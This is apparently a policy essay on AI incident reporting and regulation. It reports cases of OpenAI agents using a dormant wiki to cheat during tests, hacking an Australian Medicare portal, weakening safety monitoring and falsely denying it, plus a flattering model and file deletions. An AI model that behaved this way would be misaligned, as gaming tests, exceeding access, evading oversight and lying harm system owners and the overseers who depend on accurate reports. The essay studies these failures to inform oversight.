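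Earlier in the year, OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki for software developers and used it as a message board. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the agents used the site to cheat during tests, among other things. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which the company explained that it had considered the episode similar to others it had already shared.

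In June, an OpenAI agent hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The government did not hear about it until September, a delay that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He said nobody believed "at this stage" that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

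Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages show delays in Canberra as well as at OpenAI.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit the usual division between checks before release and monitoring afterwards, because the models caused harm during a check and post-market rules cover products on the market. A company therefore needs to assess the test environment before it starts the test. It could have a red team try to break out, allow connections only to approved addresses, and log every attempt to reach any other address. These ordinary security measures could have prevented or at least exposed much of what happened at Hugging Face and on the wiki.

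I would class these incidents mainly as failures to consider the whole system, because the danger came from combining capable models with a way to reach other people's computers. Only the details were unanticipated. Few people would have listed a dormant German wiki as a hazard, but loss of control is one of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, and OpenAI says that before July it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways.

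In September, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such incidents and said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for doing so. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover these events. Herbosch considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the EU's AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. Even if the Medicare breach had happened in Europe, it would probably not have met the Act's definition of a serious incident, because reading files on a statistics portal does not injure anyone or irreversibly disrupt infrastructure.

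In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it also asked whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. Some evidence suggests they are. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI had found that the written reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. Logs, too, are useful only if the system they record cannot turn them off. In October, ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it.

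### What incident reports leave out

Incidents reveal a problem only after someone has been hurt or nearly hurt. They also reveal some kinds of harm much better than others. A car in a construction zone is obvious to everyone nearby, but if a CV sorter slightly underrates older applicants, each of them sees only one rejection and cannot see the pattern. The employer could find it by comparing thousands of results, if it had recorded applicants' ages.

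Even obvious harms often go unreported. The best figures come from medicine, where Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects in 2006. In the median study, 94% of the side effects that researchers found had never reached the official reporting system. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. If AI incidents went unreported at the median rate, ten reports would mean about 170 incidents, and the range would put the total between about 55 and 500. There is no comparable estimate for AI, and the rate probably differs a great deal between car crashes and bad advice.

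Public databases add their own bias because many of their entries come from the news. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. An AI system wrote its summary, and the monitor classified the event based on a news article. This approach can cover the whole world with little effort, but it favours famous companies and dramatic failures. Such entries also usually lack the details an engineer would need to find the cause, such as the exact instructions and the steps the agent took, partly because that information can be private.

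Counts are hard to compare for the same reason. OpenAI has published 19 cases, but its agents are not necessarily worse than those of a company that has published none. As with recalls of medical devices, a higher count may mean only that somebody looked harder or was more open, and a regulator that treated the count as a score would discourage both scrutiny and openness. Calculating a rate would also require usage figures for each system, which few companies publish.

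Evidence from incidents also goes out of date. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within a week, so measurements of its effects on users would not have applied to the next version, although the general lesson still held.

### Stricter checks or faster responses?

The best argument for putting more effort into checks before release is that some harms cannot be undone. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o, but nobody can recall a stolen file or instructions for a weapon once they have spread. For harms like these, detecting them in an hour is hardly better than detecting them in a month. Companies can also release a product to hundreds of millions of people within two days, which leaves little time to learn from the first few victims.

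All three cases give this argument some support, because each company had a warning before the worst problems occurred. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament add that the heaviest duties on AI companies depend on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

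Faster detection is valuable because it also works for risks nobody has thought of. For many harms, the total damage is roughly the number of people affected each day multiplied by the number of days until somebody fixes the problem, so halving the delay roughly halves the damage, whatever the cause. Better testing before release reduces only the failures that the tests provoke, and the rarest ones would take an impractical number of trials to find. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it spot subtle problems. The statistics of rare failures support this conclusion, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in believing it.

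A company can reasonably release a product and watch it closely if failures would be visible, reversible and fairly mild, but it has to do most of the checking before release if they would be hidden or permanent. An agent that can break into other organisations' computers belongs in the second group, and the company should treat it that way from the first internal test.

Releasing a product in stages limits the damage from a failure only if somebody recognises the failure before the next stage begins. If OpenAI had given its flattering update to 1% of users for a week, about five million people would have used it instead of up to 500 million. But the company did try the update on a small group first, and the results looked good because nobody was measuring flattery.
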